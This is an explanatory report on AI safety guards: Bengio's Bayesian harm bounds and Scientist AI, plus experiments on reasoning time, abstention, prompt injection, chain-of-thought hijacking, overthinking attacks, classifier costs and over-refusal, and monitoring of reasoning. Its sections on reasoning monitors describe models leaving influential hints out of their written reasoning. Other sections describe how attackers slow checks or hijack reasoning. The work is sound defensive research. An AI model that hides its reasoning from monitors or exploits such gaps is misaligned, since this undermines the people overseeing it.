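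Some training and sampling methods resemble quantilizers. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* gives the example of taking the best of N sampled answers, which makes any harmful type of answer at most N times as likely. The commenter also notes that developers often penalise a model during training for moving away from its starting version. That penalty is weaker than a quantilizer's limit because it depends on an average over answers. A model could give an answer 10 percent of the time that its starting version gave one time in a million, and still incur a smaller penalty than a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent. The starting version also learned from internet text, which is not a trusted distribution.

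Few chatbots resemble Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles. A chatbot can write almost anything, rather than choosing from a short list of permitted answers as a spam filter does. When people rate a chatbot's answers during training, its reward depends on how the answers affect their readers, an incentive that the counterfactual oracle removes. Training on mathematics problems with an automatic checker is closer to the counterfactual oracle's design, because the model can earn its reward without anyone reading the answer.

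## A bound on harm that improves with more computing

In Bostrom's argument, extra computing power looks dangerous because an oracle might seize it just to become slightly more certain. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, published by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in February 2024, proposes using it for safety instead. An oracle would guard another AI system by estimating how likely each proposed action or answer is to cause harm, and blocking those that are too risky. With more computing, its estimates would come closer to the best that anyone could make from the same data. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* adds that this improvement doesn't depend on collecting ever more data.

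### Why an average isn't cautious enough

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics. Its oracle starts with a list of theories about how the world works. Each has a prior, which is its probability before any observations. After an observation, the oracle multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of the observation under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and each theory's new probability is called its posterior.

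Suppose a hospital's AI system proposes giving a patient two drugs together, and the guard should block anything with more than a 5 percent chance of serious harm. Two theories fit the data. Theory A has a posterior probability of 90 percent, and under it the chance of harm is 0.1 percent. Theory B has a posterior probability of 10 percent, and under it the chance of harm is 30 percent. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 30 ≈ 3.1 percent, so a guard that uses the average approves the combination. If theory B is correct, the patient faces a 30 percent chance of serious harm, which is six times the guard's limit.

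If the posteriors are well founded, the average correctly predicts how many of these decisions will cause harm. But this guard is supposed to keep the risk of every approved action below 5 percent, so it has to use B's 30 percent.

A guard that used the highest estimate of harm from any theory would block every action, because somebody can always write down a theory in which the next action ends in disaster. The theorems therefore specify how plausible a theory has to be before its estimate counts.

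### Independent observations

In the simpler case, the observations are independent and come from a source that never changes. The guard multiplies each theory's posterior by its estimate of harm, then uses the estimate from the theory with the highest product as its bound. In the drug example, the products are 0.09 percent for A and 3 percent for B, so the bound is B's estimate, 30 percent.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, this bound is never below the true risk. With enough independent data, the correct theory gets the highest posterior and keeps it. Let p be its posterior and h its estimate of harm, and let p′ and h′ be those of the selected theory. Then

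p · h′ ≥ p′ · h′ ≥ p · h.

The first inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the correct one, and the second because no theory has a higher product than the selected one. Dividing by p gives h′ ≥ h.

The proof assumes that the list contains the correct theory with a prior above zero, and that no two theories on it make identical predictions. It doesn't determine how many observations are enough. If B is correct but its posterior is still only 0.1 percent, B's product is lower than A's, so the guard selects A and reports a risk of 0.1 percent instead of 30 percent.

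### Dependent observations

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it does now affects what it sees next. The correct theory may then never reach the top of the list, but it is unlikely to fall very far. The inverse of its posterior isn't expected to grow, so Ville's inequality applies to it, as it does to the betting accounts in the online version of PAC Reasoning. For any δ between 0 and 1,

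P(the correct theory's posterior ever falls below δ × its prior) ≤ δ.

The guard ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if any kept theory puts the risk above the limit. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the correct theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk estimate among the kept theories is never below the true risk for any action.

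If the correct theory has a prior of 1 percent and δ is 5 percent, α must be below 0.0005. Both drug theories then stay on the list. If α were 0.2, B would drop off and the bound would fall from 30 percent to 0.1 percent. The paper also has a simpler bound, which is the highest product of posterior and estimated harm, divided by the product of δ and the correct theory's prior. Here that is 3 percent divided by 0.0005, or 6,000 percent, which is too high to be useful.

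Setting α requires a lower limit on the prior of the correct theory, and this limit may be extremely small. Bengio's February post suggests halving a theory's prior for every bit needed to write it down. A correct theory of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, would have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. A guard with an α below that might have to keep far more theories than any computer could check, and some of them would probably predict disaster from almost any action. An operator who wants a useful guard would have to choose a larger α and give up the proof.

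### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guards on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever can have any of ten features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. The oracle has one theory for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, all with the same prior. A lever's average payout is the number of paying features it has, and single payouts vary around this with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that prefers levers with high expected payouts can pull up to 25 times.

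The machine explodes and ends the game if a single payout exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at the average payout of a typical machine's best lever. The most profitable lever is therefore also the most dangerous, and on a typical machine each pull of it has roughly a one-half chance of causing an explosion. The guards forbid levers whose estimated risk is above a limit, and the game also ends if they forbid all ten. Over 10,000 games for each setting, the results were:

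| Guard | Explosions | Payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the correct theory | Almost none at low limits, many at a limit of 10 percent | Generally higher than with the average |
| Uses the average over all theories | None at low limits, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the correct theory |
| Rule for dependent data, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely forbids a lever | Higher up to a point, then cut short by explosions |
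| Rule for dependent data, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it forbids almost every lever |
| Rule for independent data | Few | Low |

With α near 0, the guard stayed this restrictive even when the researchers raised the risk limit. With intermediate values of α, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes with more explosions and lower payouts. So the experiment doesn't show that the cautious rule is better than averaging. But the experiment also favours averaging, because the researchers drew each hidden list from the same distribution that the oracle used as its prior. A bound would be most useful when the oracle's prior is badly wrong, as a real oracle's could be.

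The theorem guarantees 95 percent reliability here only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With larger values of α, the guard overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem requires. But these overestimates were mostly for the safer levers. When α was large, the guard usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion.

Even if the guard's risk estimates are exact, it limits only the risk of each individual pull. If each pull has a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93 percent.

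### What a time limit does to the guard

A computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly to 1,024 theories. With 100 features instead of ten, there would be about 10³⁰ theories, and computing even rough probabilities is NP-hard in general. Bengio therefore wants to train a neural network to estimate the posteriors. Most of the computing would happen during training, and the network would answer quickly afterwards. But the theorems concern exact posteriors, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem.

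Some of these errors are fairly harmless. If the network rates a wrong theory as plausible, the guard may block too many actions. Bengio considers it much more serious if the network misses a plausible theory, because the guard may then rate a harmful action as safe with high confidence.

The guard can also use computing on each question to draw theories at random from its estimated posterior and check what they predict. If a worrying theory has a posterior of 0.1 percent, 1,000 draws miss it 37 percent of the time and 3,000 draws about 5 percent. At 10 milliseconds per draw, 3,000 draws take 30 seconds unless several processors run them in parallel. Bengio suggests a faster search that draws theories in proportion to their posterior multiplied by the harm they predict. In the drug example, it would pick theory B 97 percent of the time instead of 10 percent.

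A shorter time limit makes this kind of guard less cautious. Its bound is the highest risk it has found so far, which starts low and can only rise. If time runs out, it may approve an action because it hasn't yet reached the theory that would have led it to block the action. With branch and bound, the bound starts too high and comes down, as in the knapsack example, so an interrupted guard blocks too much. Bengio would prefer a branch-and-bound certificate, which his collaborator David Dalrymple proposed to explore.

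More draws hardly help if the network has given the worrying theory far too low a probability. If it estimates one in a million instead of one in 1,000, 3,000 draws will miss the theory 99.7 percent of the time. Bengio proposes also searching among theories to which the network assigns a low probability, and making sure that every theory in the scientific literature is considered. The guard could still miss a danger that no known theory predicts.

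The agent may also learn which actions the guard misjudges. Suppose the guard wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. If the guard's errors are independent, an agent that tries 10,000 such actions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

### Missing theories and undefined harm

More computing doesn't help if the correct theory isn't on the list. Suppose a coin is fair, but the list contains only two theories, that it lands heads 60 percent of the time and that it lands heads 40 percent of the time. After 10,000 tosses, there will often be about 100 more heads than tails. This makes the first theory about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as probable as the second, so the oracle assigns a probability of almost 1 to a false theory. Later tosses will eventually make the other theory just as probable. A better computer would only calculate these wrong posteriors more exactly. Bengio addresses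 this by allowing every theory that someone could write as a computer program, but this makes the list infinite and the search much harder.

Somebody also has to define harm. Bengio wants people to describe it in ordinary language and the oracle to consider every plausible interpretation. Data can't always show which interpretation is right. "This causes harm" and "this causes the sensor to record harm" lead to the same observations while the sensor works. With a small enough α, the guard will probably keep both theories. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor, if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

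For some rules, no guard can be perfect however long it runs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the rule. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. A guard against programs that run forever must therefore let some of them through or block infinitely many harmless ones. The proof doesn't show how common such errors are in practice.

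### The Scientist AI

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop an oracle of this kind, which he calls Scientist AI (TIME, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. Its training data separate facts from claims, so a web page's claim that the Earth is flat counts only as evidence that somebody wrote this. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people read its answers, much as a counterfactual oracle gets no reward for answers that people read.

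The predictor can answer with a single pass through its network. This is fast, but the answer may contradict its other answers. It can also take longer and average over several sets of relevant statements. A second network proposes these sets, and the predictor estimates how probable they are. An operator could reserve the slower method for risky questions.

The guard adds a safety margin to allow for approximation error. If its estimates are within 0.4 percentage points of the exact posterior and the risk limit is 1 percent, it approves only actions with an estimated risk below 0.6 percent. With a margin of 1 point, it couldn't approve anything. More computing would narrow the margin, so the guard could approve more actions at the same level of safety. But the paper leaves it to future work to measure how large the margin has to be.

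A guard that can't decide in time can withhold the answer. The paper assumes that withholding is the safe choice, but in an emergency it often isn't. Small risks can also add up over many answers, as they do over many pulls of the slot machine.

The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training accidentally produces a predictor with hidden goals. The probability of this is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either in practice. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computing, which a time limit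 makes more likely.

### What LawZero and others had tested by late 2026

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposed experiments to test the theory's assumptions. Later that July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that the organisation had about 40 staff and wanted first to build a guard for existing models. The research featured on LawZero's website in November included an experiment on whether existing language models detect disturbances in their own internal activity, but no test of a trained Scientist AI. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that critics worry the system might arrive too late to matter, because other companies' models are improving so fast.

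*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether existing models already have the consistency that the Scientist AI is meant to learn. For example, a model might judge from a news source's record that the source is 70 percent likely to be careful. If the model thinks a report is 90 percent likely to be true if the source is careful and 50 percent likely if it is careless, it should also think the report is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 percent likely to be true overall. Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately, so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

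On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap of the seven models, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50 percent. Large gaps were a useful warning, since direct answers with a large gap had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those with a small one, depending on the model. But a model's direct and calculated answers can agree and both be wrong, so a small gap doesn't show that a risk estimate is safe to use.

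The models weren't more consistent when they reasoned for longer. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 16,900, yet DeepSeek's average gap was nearly twice as large. Potash also found no link between reasoning length and consistency when the same model reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than another. The models chose these lengths themselves, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an operator raised the reasoning budget. It suggests, though, that extra reasoning tokens can't replace the training Bengio proposes. Checking consistency also takes more computing, because a question that depends on one unknown fact with two possible values requires five calls to the model instead of one.

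## Experiments on thinking time and safety

Researchers have also given existing models more or less time to reason and measured how safely they behave. The most ordinary harm is a confident wrong answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a child's dose of medicine can call a pharmacist if it answers "I don't know", but may use a wrong number if it gives one.

### When a guess pays

In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) give one point for a right answer, give none for an abstention and deduct r points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − r(1 − p) points on average, which is more than abstaining earns when p is greater than r/(1 + r).

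| Scoring rule | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| Exam odds | 0 | 0% |
| Jeopardy odds | 1 | 50% |
| High-stakes odds | 20 | 95.2% |

Most benchmarks use exam odds, which carry no penalty for wrong answers, so a model should guess even when it is unlikely to be right. In the AIME mathematics competition, for example, every answer is a number from 000 to 999, and a blind guess is right about once in 1,000 tries, but a model scored under exam odds should still guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that such scoring encourages models and the laboratories that train them to attempt every question.

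Jurayj and colleagues tested two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. They used budget forcing to hold the models to between 500 and 8,000 tokens. They measured confidence as the probability that a model assigned to the digits of its answer, and accepted the answer only if its confidence was above a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

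As the budget grew, R1's average confidence in its correct answers rose, even though those answers now included harder problems. With the 0.95 threshold, R1 gave few answers at small budgets, but those were very accurate. At larger budgets it gave more answers, and the share that were correct sometimes fell.

The penalty for wrong answers determines whether that trade is worthwhile. Suppose a short budget yields five answers, all correct, and a long one yields 15, of which 13 are correct. The long budget raises the score from 5 to 11 at Jeopardy odds but lowers it from 5 to −27 at high-stakes odds. In the high-stakes case, the operator should keep the short budget or raise the threshold.

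At Jeopardy odds, both models scored much better with the 0.95 threshold than when they answered everything. R1 also scored much better than s1 at large budgets, although the two had scored about equally at exam odds. The experiment is small, since each problem accounts for more than 3 percentage points, and its scores don't account for the computing used. Still, it shows that a larger budget can improve a model's decision about whether to answer as well as its answer, at least on problems that the model can solve with enough work.

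### Questions that more time can't answer

A model may also need to abstain because the question lacks information. If a train leaves at 3 pm for a city 200 km away and nobody gives its speed, no amount of reasoning will produce the arrival time. A model that keeps reasoning may assume a speed of 100 km/h and answer "5 pm".

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests this with 20 sets of questions, from school arithmetic to conversations between patients and doctors. Each set mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model can't do well by always abstaining. Training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at abstaining. A carefully written instruction helped, though the researchers doubt that instructions alone will make abstention reliable.

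*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses thinking time more closely than that comparison, which concerns training. In it, seven reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, so they used a large part of their budget on reasoning that could not help. The researchers then rewarded four small models for shorter reasoning, which made them better at abstaining. This is evidence for allowing less time on such questions, but the models had also received more training, so the experiment doesn't show that an operator would get the same gain by cutting the budget of an unchanged model.

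*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Its method for recognising unanswerable questions made models abstain more often and cut the tokens they spent on those questions by 30 to 50 percent on average, with little effect on accuracy on other questions. Larger models tended to abstain better in these tests, whereas AbstentionBench found no improvement with size. The choice of questions may explain the disagreement. On AbstentionBench, more accurate models abstained better on arithmetic problems with missing information but worse on questions about events after their training data ended.

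A time-limited system also gets questions that have an answer but are too hard to answer in the time allowed. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench has only two classes of question, answerable and unanswerable. A model therefore gets no credit for reporting that it can't solve a hard but answerable problem, although its user would probably prefer that to a wrong answer.

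### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge in areas such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its wrong answers divided by all its responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. In October and November 2026 the firm reported these rates:

| Model | Effort setting | Wrong answers as a share of responses that weren't correct |
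|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The effort settings differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either the model or the thinking time. The setup for the Claude result also allowed another model to answer some questions.

A rate of 50 percent means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to scoring at Jeopardy odds. Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon has 54. If A is the share of right answers, Opus's figures give A − 0.5(1 − A) = 0.48, so A is about 65 percent. The same calculation with Carbon's figures gives about 59 percent.

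| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

Opus gives more correct answers than Carbon but also guesses more, so Carbon becomes the better choice once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one. When the penalty is set for high-stakes use, both models score below zero, so a user who had to accept every answer would do better without either model.

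Testing one model at several settings gives better evidence about thinking time. In a September 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. In the firm's speed tests, which use other questions, the wait before the answer started rose from 37 to 97 seconds between those two levels, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Extra reasoning can't retrieve a fact that the model never learned, though it could in principle help the model detect that the fact is missing.

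Changes between models have been much larger. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, at maximum effort, the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had led the first version of the test with a net score of only 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. Still, developers seem to have much more influence over guessing than users have through the effort setting.

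### Resisting manipulated prompts

Some wrong answers occur because somebody wrote the input to cause them. For example, a web page might contain text addressed to any AI agent that reads it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist such attacks better when they reason for longer. The researchers did not train the models against the attacks or warn them about the attacks.

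In the simplest tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while an attacker tried to make them answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page that also contained planted instructions to output a certain word. It was easy to measure whether these attacks succeeded, and in many cases their success rate fell towards zero as the models used more computing. In some, it first rose, probably because a model also needs some computing to follow an attacker's instructions.

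The result was different when the rule itself was unclear. A request for help with plagiarism may get an answer that one reader considers general information and another considers usable advice. Attackers often found a wording for which answering wasn't clearly a violation, and more reasoning didn't bring their success rate down. Zaremba and colleagues list four things that a model needs:

- It must be able to tell instructions from other text.
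- Somebody must have written down what is allowed.
- The model must know those rules.
- It must be able to apply them to unfamiliar cases.

Their experiments show that longer reasoning helps with the last of these. It can't supply a rule that nobody has written.

A low success rate per attempt may also be too high if a determined attacker can keep trying. In some of the tests, attackers had up to 25 tries. Even if more reasoning lowered the success rate to 1 percent per independent try, an attacker with 25 tries would have a 22 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

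Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, later found the same benefit in smaller, openly available models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only when attackers couldn't see the intermediate steps. When the reasoning was visible, robustness consistently fell as the models reasoned for longer.

This is partly because a longer text has more chances to contain something that the final answer would rightly leave out. If the chance is 1 percent for every 100 tokens, it is about 10 percent for 1,000 tokens and about 80 percent for 16,000. A company that shows customers the full reasoning has to check it as well as the answer.

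*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, by Jianli Zhao and colleagues, reported more pessimistic results in October 2025. An attack that exploits long reasoning succeeded in 94 to 100 percent of tests on four commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. This is compatible with Zaremba and colleagues' findings because the attackers influence what the model reasons about. Additional tokens help when the model uses them to apply its rules, but an attacker can try to make it use them for something else.

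*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) explains the uneven results with the hypothesis that extra computing helps more when the parts of a manipulated input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, extra computing added the most robustness to models that were already fairly robust, and differences in model size didn't explain this. An operator whose model isn't robust would therefore gain little from a longer time limit alone. The operator should first train the model on some manipulated examples, which would make each second of reasoning more useful.

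### What safety checks cost

In addition to the model's own reasoning, companies use classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. In early 2025, Anthropic described its first "constitutional classifiers", trained from a written list of rules. In a test with 10,000 artificial attack prompts, they cut the attackers' success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also increased the computing needed per request by 23.7 percent and led the model to refuse an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary requests.

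Anthropic's second generation of classifiers, announced in January 2026, adds about 1 percent to the computing and refuses about 0.05 percent of harmless requests. At ten million harmless requests a day, that is 5,000 mistaken refusals, compared with 38,000 for the first generation. Most of the reduction in computing comes from checking in two stages. The first check takes very little computing and uses signals from inside the model while it writes. Only suspicious exchanges go to the second check, a larger classifier. If the second check takes half as much computing as the answer and runs on 2 percent of exchanges, it adds 1 percent to the total.

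These figures measure the amount of computing, which can differ from the delay a user notices. A classifier on its own processor can check the question while the model works on the answer, and can check the answer as the model writes it. The user then notices a delay only if the check takes longer than the reasoning. A check that must finish before the model starts adds its full running time to the wait. Meta reported in 2024 that one of its smallest safety classifiers needed up to 2.5 seconds on an ordinary phone before it began to output a verdict.

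Such a delay matters more when the rest of the wait is short. In Artificial Analysis's speed tests, GPT-6 Astra started its answer after about 3 seconds at low effort and 200 seconds at maximum effort. A 2.5-second check beforehand would lengthen the wait by about 80 percent at low effort and about 1 percent at maximum effort. Services that promise quick replies therefore have the strongest reason to shorten or skip a slow check.

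### When the deadline arrives before the verdict

Suppose 10,000 requests arrive, of which ten are harmful, and the check hasn't finished for 100 of them by the deadline. The operator then has four options:

| Response to an unfinished check | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No answer | No help |
| Wait | Full answer, but late | Blocked if the check catches it |
| Pass to a weaker model | Poorer answer, probably on time | Perhaps some help, but less capable |
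| Release the answer anyway | Full answer on time | Full help |

If harmful requests take no longer to check than others, releasing the answers whose checks are unfinished lets through only 0.1 harmful ones on average. But if attackers can make a check run slowly, all ten harmful requests may be among the unfinished ones, and their answers would be released too. Refusing all unfinished requests prevents this, but it also turns away about 100 people who did nothing wrong.

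Waiting keeps both the answer and the protection, so it is the best choice when nothing depends on the deadline. But someone who asks what to do about a swallowed cleaning product can't wait, and a refusal could hurt them too. In that case, a short answer prepared and checked in advance, such as the number of a poison centre, would be better than any of the four choices.

Passing the question to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities, as with detailed help for a cyberattack. It makes much less sense when the danger comes from mistakes, because the weaker model will usually make more of them. The weaker model may also be easier to manipulate, so its answer needs to be checked too.

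Anthropic's automatic switch to another model is a simpler case, because it happens after the company's filters have already declined a request. Such switches can be fairly frequent on demanding work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 used a fallback model on nine of 122 assignments, or 7 percent, in a test of professional work. The test's leaderboard left these nine out of Fable's score, but a customer can't ignore them. If Fable scored 50 percent on the other 113 and the fallback model scored zero on the nine, the score over all 122 would be 46 percent.

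### Reading longer reasoning

People or monitoring programs can sometimes find an error by reading the steps that led to it, and longer reasoning gives them more steps to examine. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well one model could detect another's misbehaviour from its written reasoning. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. They also found that a smaller model at high effort can match the ability of a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor, though this requires more computing and makes the user wait longer.

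But a long explanation can still be incomplete. In May 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues compared responses whose length the models had chosen themselves, and a model may write more when it has to construct a justification that leaves out the hint. Guan and colleagues also varied the effort setting, which gives better evidence of what an operator gains by allowing more time. Neither result shows that a monitor will find every error.

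Long reasoning is also impractical for people to check. In Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote about 27,000 tokens per task at maximum effort, and Claude Fable 5.1 about 78,000. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 80 minutes to read GPT-6 Astra's output for one task and almost four hours to read Claude Fable 5.1's, assuming that most of it was readable text. Another model can read it much faster, but a monitor that waits for the complete reasoning adds to the delay, and one that reads the reasoning as it is written may have to judge it before the decisive step appears.

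### Inputs that make a model reason too long

If a model's thinking time has no limit, whoever writes its input partly controls how long it thinks. *OverThink*, by Abhinav Kumar and colleagues (2025), showed that certain material in a text can make a reasoning model work far longer than the user's question requires, while its answer stays correct. The models used up to 18 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of questions and up to 46 times as many on another. Zaremba and colleagues had already suggested that attackers might trap reasoning models in unproductive thinking.

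At 50 tokens a second and a price of $50 per million tokens, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 20 seconds and cost 5 cents. Forty-six times as many tokens take more than 15 minutes and cost $2.30. The user sees a normal answer, so the only signs of the extra reasoning are the delay and the bill. On a busy server, other users' answers slow down too.

A limit of 4,000 tokens would stop the same request after 80 seconds and cap its cost at 20 cents. But the model may then have no answer to return, so an attacker could still prevent a reply. An operator could reduce this problem by reserving some tokens for a final answer or an "I don't know", and by watching for requests that use many more tokens than similar ones. Unanswerable questions can also waste tokens without any attack.

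### Which results still apply

The case for more thinking time is strongest when a problem is hard but solvable and mistakes carry a moderate penalty, when an attacker is trying to get around clear rules, and when a monitor reads the reasoning. Less time is better when the question lacks the information needed to answer it, when outsiders can read every intermediate step, or when the input is causing the extra work. For factual questions, the only comparison between effort levels shows almost no difference.

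Nearly all the controlled experiments on robustness and abstention used small models or models that developers have since replaced. The o1 models, DeepSeek R1, s1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all date from 2024 or early 2025. The attack rates from October 2025 also come from older models, so they are a poor guide to how often the same attack succeeds today. The guessing figures are recent, but they compare different models at different settings. Even GPT-6 Astra, the only leading model from 2026 with results here for several effort levels, had a successor within eleven weeks.
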